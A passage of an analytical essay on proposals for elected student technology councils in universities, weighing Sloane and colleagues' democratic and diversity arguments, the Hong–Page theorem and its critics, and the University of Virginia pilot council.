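These figures show that students have little power, but the article gives no earlier count that would show a decline. Its abstract cites "recently changed state laws" as evidence of one, yet the article never names a law that took away a seat or a vote, and it acknowledges that the number of student seats kept rising for decades after the 1970s. Students' influence may have fallen anyway, because a lone trustee without a movement behind them is easy to ignore. The argument for including students doesn't depend on a decline, though. A seat on a board gives a student little say over which app the dining hall uses, so the EDUCAUSE poll is better evidence for that argument than the board figures.

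### Students as consumers

Sloane and her co-authors studied student participation in technology decisions across more than 6,300 American universities. They found that the student technology groups some universities already have mostly treat students as consumers who give IT departments feedback on products. The groups tend to be ad hoc, and their members are typically volunteers whom the university appoints. This is what the 2022 paper calls participation as consultation.

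The finding is plausible and fits the EDUCAUSE results, but the authors don't explain how or when they searched, how many groups they found, or how they decided that a group treated its members as consumers. They also name none of the groups. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and the 6 percent of institutions that reported student decision-makers suggest that some exist. Describing even two or three could have helped show whether students with real authority choose different technology. The authors propose an elected student technology council instead.

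### The National Academies session

Sloane and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman co-chaired the planning committee for a 2024 workshop series at the US National Academies, which advise the country on science and technology. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records the series, and the opinions in it are those of the individual speakers, not the committee. Sloane and Nathanael Fast of the University of Southern California opened the 11 June session on widening participation in AI, but the record of that session includes no argument attributed to her.

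Several speakers addressed the problem she would raise in her reply that autumn. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan described moving from traditional participatory design to a version that shares decisions with a community from the start, instead of asking for its input after the important choices have been made. Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that communities often enter the conversation only after something has harmed them, and then have to spend their own time and money.

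Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described how his team used Polis, an online tool for collecting and analysing opinions, to let members of the public suggest and deliberate on rules for how an AI model should behave. The developers then used this input to write rules for further training. Ganguli said the resulting model seemed less biased, though he thought outside validation would be valuable. In answer to Sloane's questions, the participants were members of the public, Anthropic convened them, and its developers decided how to use their input. This process was more open than writing the rules in private, but the public could not require the developers to adopt a rule.

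National Academies speakers on labour were more sceptical about what participation achieves without power. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued that telling workers about data collection is not enough, because few have the collective strength to act on what they learn. Krystal Kauffman, who represented two organisations concerned with data work, had not yet seen a successful case of worker-led design in that field. Asked for successes outside union contracts, Dubal and Thomas Kochan of MIT pointed to university faculty who had collectively decided how their campuses would use and restrict new technology, but they thought faculty were perhaps unique in having enough power to do so. Students on the same campuses lack that power, though they use much of the same software.

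At a follow-up session on 2 July, covered in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), speakers discussed the practical terms of participation. Sheena Erete of the University of Maryland called for fair pay and relationships that continue between projects. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society warned that organisations can exhaust community experts by repeatedly consulting the same ones. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted organisations to publish what they learned from communities and what they changed as a result. This would make empty consultation easier to spot, because organisations would have to disclose when they had changed nothing.

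In *Charting a safer path for AI*, a University of Virginia news article about the series, Sloane said she hoped the proceedings would help people take part in decisions about "AI procurement, use, innovation, and governance". She also said that, even without federal regulation, organisations should adopt guidelines on AI risk because it is "in their best interest". That claim is more optimistic about company incentives than the 2022 paper. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 article, which describes universities and vendors gaining insights and savings from student data while students carry the long-term risk. Institutions that benefit in this way have little selfish reason to give students a say.

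## The student technology council as shared governance

Sloane first proposed student technology councils in a Times Higher Education opinion piece, *Biden’s AI executive order underlines need for student technology councils* (2023). Five days earlier, President Joe Biden had issued an order on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Sloane welcomed the order but complained that it left out students while supporting educators who use AI in the classroom.

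Fortune's *A vigorous debate* counted about a dozen mentions of education in the order, but discussing education doesn't necessarily give students the part in decisions that Sloane wanted them to have. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Chris MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Education Executive Order* describes a later Trump order that created a task force, proposed an AI challenge for students and supported training and apprenticeships. These measures prepare students to use AI but don't give them a say in which systems their universities adopt. A university can give students that say without a federal order.

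### The design

In the 2025 article, Sloane and colleagues set out how a council would work. Students would elect its members for two-year terms. It would advise faculty and administrators on what technology to buy, how to use it to improve learning and student life, and how to govern it and the data it collects. The council would issue at least one recommendation a semester and involve other students through events such as town halls. It would also advise on including students in committees that deal with technology, such as those on AI use or athletes' data. It could not sanction anyone for how they use technology.

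The proposal draws on university honor councils and, for its structure, on the German Ethics Council. Honor councils are student bodies that judge cases of lying, cheating and stealing. They usually have elected leaders and are funded but not controlled by the university. The German Ethics Council advises the federal government and parliament on ethical questions in fields such as medicine and law. Its members are experts who serve four-year terms, meet monthly and hold public events. The student technology council would have neither an honor council's power to decide cases nor the Ethics Council's mandate in federal law.

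The 2023 essay was looser about membership, since existing student organisations would have appointed the members, but it placed stricter duties on the university. Sloane wrote that the council's input "should be mandatory" before a university bought technology affecting students, such as software that predicts their success. Leaders would have to acknowledge each recommendation, and anyone who departed from it would have to explain why. The 2025 article cites the essay and gives students a better way to choose their representatives, but it leaves out these duties, so the representatives have less claim to a response.

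### The democratic argument

Sloane and colleagues give two justifications for including students. The democratic one draws on the political theorists Bernard Manin, Elly Stein and Jane Mansbridge, who argue that because political decisions bind everyone, they are legitimate only if everyone has a right to take part in the deliberation. Universities make decisions about technology that bind students, and they describe their mission as preparing citizens for democracy, so they should let students deliberate about technology.

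The article concedes that this may fail. Universities are hierarchical, students mostly don't consent to the people who govern them, and some scholars think this is how it should be. If those scholars are right, the authors write, a democratic case for deliberation becomes "highly questionable".

The appeal to a university's mission is a weak argument for shared governance, because an institution can teach democracy without being run democratically. The principle that people should have a say in decisions that bind them is harder to dismiss. The Scandinavian researchers who began participatory design wanted workers to have more control inside companies, even though nobody thought those companies were democracies. Students who cannot refuse a system have a similar claim to some say over it.

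The article only partly answers one argument against student participation. The American Association of University Professors has cited students' inexperience and the fact that they soon leave, so they don't bear responsibility for what they decide. The article replies that students adopt technology early and use it heavily, which addresses their inexperience but not their leaving. Its evidence that universities and vendors keep student data after graduation is a better answer, because it shows that former students do live with the consequences of decisions about technology.

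A council elected on low turnout would struggle to claim that it spoke for the student body, especially when an administration disliked its advice. The Cavalier Daily (2025), the University of Virginia's student newspaper, quoted a student who was tired of critics declaring self-governance dead because "only 12 percent of students voted", though the remark doesn't establish the actual turnout.

### The diversity argument and the Hong–Page theorem

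The other justification, which doesn't depend on whether universities should be democratic, is that including students leads to better decisions. When people deliberate, they learn facts and preferences they didn't know. Administrators and professors have similar experience, so each additional one adds less that is new. Students bring what the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls cognitive diversity, meaning different ways of representing a problem, categorising it, searching for solutions and predicting effects. According to a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a diverse group can outperform a group of more able people. Sloane and colleagues conclude that processes that include less expert students "will result in better decisions" than those that exclude them.

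Hong and Page treat a problem as a set of possible answers, each with a value. A problem solver is a rule that takes one answer and returns another that is at least as good. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four answers and three solvers:

| Starting answer (value) | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
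|---|---|---|---|
| A (1/4) | B | A | B |
| B (1/2) | B | C | B |
| C (3/4) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best individual. But it gets stuck at B when it starts from A, and so would a hundred copies of it. If Solver 2 joins, it moves the pair from B to C, and Solver 1 then moves them to D. Together they find the best answer from any starting point.

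The theorem generalises this. If solvers are drawn at random from a pool with unlimited copies of each type, then with probability one there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals.

The result requires that everyone value the answers in the same way and that no two answers be equally good. No solver ever makes an answer worse, but every solver fails to find the best answer from some starting point. Someone in the pool must be able to improve any answer that is not the best, and the solvers take turns until nobody can improve it further. There must also be a single best solver, so that the group of "best individuals" consists entirely of copies of that solver. Since copies add nothing, the theorem in effect compares a varied team with one person.

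### The critics and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". In one of her counterexamples, which Romaniega reproduces, two middling answers have the same value, so the solvers move back and forth between them and never reach the best one. The original theorem was false as stated because it did not exclude such ties, but adding that condition repairs it.

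Her more serious charge was that the theorem is trivial, and Romaniega develops that argument. The assumptions already guarantee that the best solver sometimes fails and that someone else can always improve on a wrong answer. A group containing all the necessary solvers is then bound to win, and the probability theory shows only that a large enough random draw will include them. The same assumptions imply that this group always finds the perfect answer and agrees on it unanimously, which real committees rarely do. Romaniega also objects to how the theorem treats copies of a solver, since several copies of a brilliant mathematician could divide up the work. He concludes that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic.

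He goes too far when he writes that no group without Solver 1 can outperform it in the four-answer example. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach C from A, B or C, and stay at D if they start there. Their average is 13/16, higher than Solver 1's 3/4. The theorem's assumptions may be contrived, but people who fail in different places can still make up for one another's failures.

According to Romaniega, the published replies to Thompson mostly defend Hong and Page's computer simulations, which are separate from the theorem. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2023) describes the simulations. Possible solutions lie on a circle, and each agent looks for a better one by checking certain positions ahead of the group's current best. Varied teams of middling agents outperformed more uniform teams of top performers. *Does (mis)communication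 mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) explains that experts at a task tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. Random groups are more varied than expert groups only under certain conditions, such as when the problem has many false peaks and there are many ways to search.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar but failed when they tried an abstract statistical problem. This evidence supports the claim that diversity can beat ability, but not that adding students to a committee will improve its decisions.

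### The case without the theorem

The theorem fits campus technology badly because it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. Sloane and colleagues complain that universities pursue efficiency and revenue while students want privacy and the deletion of their data when they leave. An administrator may see an attendance tracker as an improvement while a student sees it as a loss, and taking turns to improve the plan won't resolve that disagreement. The theorem also concerns people who solve a problem together, whereas a council that sends advice to a separate committee isn't part of the group making the decision.

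Other research on groups doesn't fill the gap. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) reports that 10 to 20 percent of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic problem, compared with around 70 percent of groups. This is good evidence for talking problems through, but a committee of professors could benefit in the same way. *The more the merrier?* (2018) suggests that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to prove correct, and choosing exam software is arguably such a problem. However, the study used nominal groups, whose members do not deliberate together, so it is only weak evidence against a council.

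The case for including students can be made more simply, without a theorem. Students know how a system works in daily use, and administrators have misjudged what students will tolerate, as the mass opt-out from Wi-Fi attendance tracking at Virginia Commonwealth University showed. A committee should have this information, but a good survey or an appointed panel could supply much of it. The reason to have students elect their representatives is that students are entitled to choose who speaks for them, a democratic argument the authors were ready to do without.

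### The council at Virginia

In April 2026, Sloane was still trying to establish a student technology council at her own university. The Cavalier Daily's *The Student Technology Council aims for student technology self-governance* described a plan for 12 representatives: two from each of the four undergraduate classes, two graduate students and two professional students. The Honor Committee and Student Council would each have an ex officio member. Sloane's lab was seeking "special status", which the university gives to organisations that carry out duties on its behalf, because she thought it would give students actual power. In *The case for the Student Technology Council*, the student columnist Celeste Wetmore (2026) added that the status would bring university funding and official mentorship.

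A council was operating by September. According to The Cavalier Daily's *Student Technology Council aims to represent students on technological issues* (2026), it had 20 members, and its inaugural chair, Kayla Kim, hoped to make it a branch of Student Council. The project page, DTD Lab's *Student Technology Council*, lists 21 members without explaining how they were chosen. One member's biography calls the group a pilot. None of the biographies identifies a graduate or professional student, although the plan reserved four seats for them. The pilot therefore does not yet match the representative body described in April. The council will also have to reconcile the plan's seats for each class with the two-year terms reported in the article, since a student elected in their final year would normally graduate halfway through.

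Student Council already does some of this work. In December 2025 it passed a resolution asking for clearer guidelines on technology updates after concerns about a service called WahooEats, as reported in The Cavalier Daily's *Student Council approves 45 new CIOs during its final meeting* (2025). A specialised council could also examine a system before the university adopts it.

A student technology council could also end up as another feedback panel. At Virginia Commonwealth University, VCU Technology Services invites students to apply to a committee that comments on the department's products and helps promote them. Sloane and colleagues want a council to be more independent than this, and elections would be the clearest way to show that independence.

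### Advice that a university can ignore

The 2022 paper recommended that developers compensate participants, design each consultation for its setting and build lasting partnerships. The council best meets the second recommendation, because its members would deal with the systems on their own campus. Sloane's lab wants to produce a blueprint for other universities, but each university would have its own council, so copying the structure wouldn't impose one campus's preferences on another.

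The design is weaker on recognising students' work. Members would have to research products, collect other students' opinions, meet officials and write recommendations. Under the 2025 article's proposal, the university would fund the council, but the article doesn't mention paying its members. University of Virginia's *Student Technology Council*, an advertisement for student researchers on the project, lists the skills they will learn but doesn't mention pay. The experience may be valuable, but unpaid service is hardest for students who need a job, and a council without them would be less representative.

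The council's survival will depend on its legal and financial position. Regular elections would let it continue as members graduate, but it lacks the German council's statutory mandate. The DTD Lab page names four backers of the Virginia project: two funds, a university lab and the Office of the Vice Provost for Digital Innovation and Online Education. A council may hesitate to criticise technology that one of its funders favours, although there is no sign that this has happened.

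The largest weakness is that the university could ignore the council. Sloane and colleagues criticise advisory seats on university boards as a form of consultation that leaves students unable to act on their concerns. They want state laws to give students votes on these boards, and enough seats for other members to take them seriously. The Cavalier Daily's *Student Council and Wise SGA call on Va. General Assembly* (2025) reports that student leaders in Virginia have also asked for voting power. The technology council would only advise, so by their own standard Sloane and colleagues overstate its power when they say it would make students "co-governors".

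There is a reasonable case for starting with an advisory council. Sloane accepted in 2023 that universities must keep some control, because students might, for example, favour letting AI write essays that are meant to teach them to argue. Published recommendations would make it more embarrassing to ignore students and give them something specific to organise around. The history in the article suggests that students gained formal power after they organised, so an advisory council could be a step towards a stronger one.

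The danger is participation-washing. A university could buy the system it wanted anyway and then point to the elected council it consulted. The election would make this more convincing, and students might find the purchase harder to oppose than if nobody had asked them.

Restoring the duties in the 2023 essay would reduce that danger without giving students a veto. The University of California, Berkeley already has a subcommittee of faculty, staff and students that, as Wetmore describes it, assesses the risks of proposed AI tools and new uses of existing ones. The subcommittee is also advisory, but its review is part of how the university considers a tool. A student council could have a similar role in purchasing, with the right to comment before the university signs a contract and to receive written reasons if the university goes against its advice. Purchases would take longer, and administrators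 would sometimes have to defend unpopular decisions in public.
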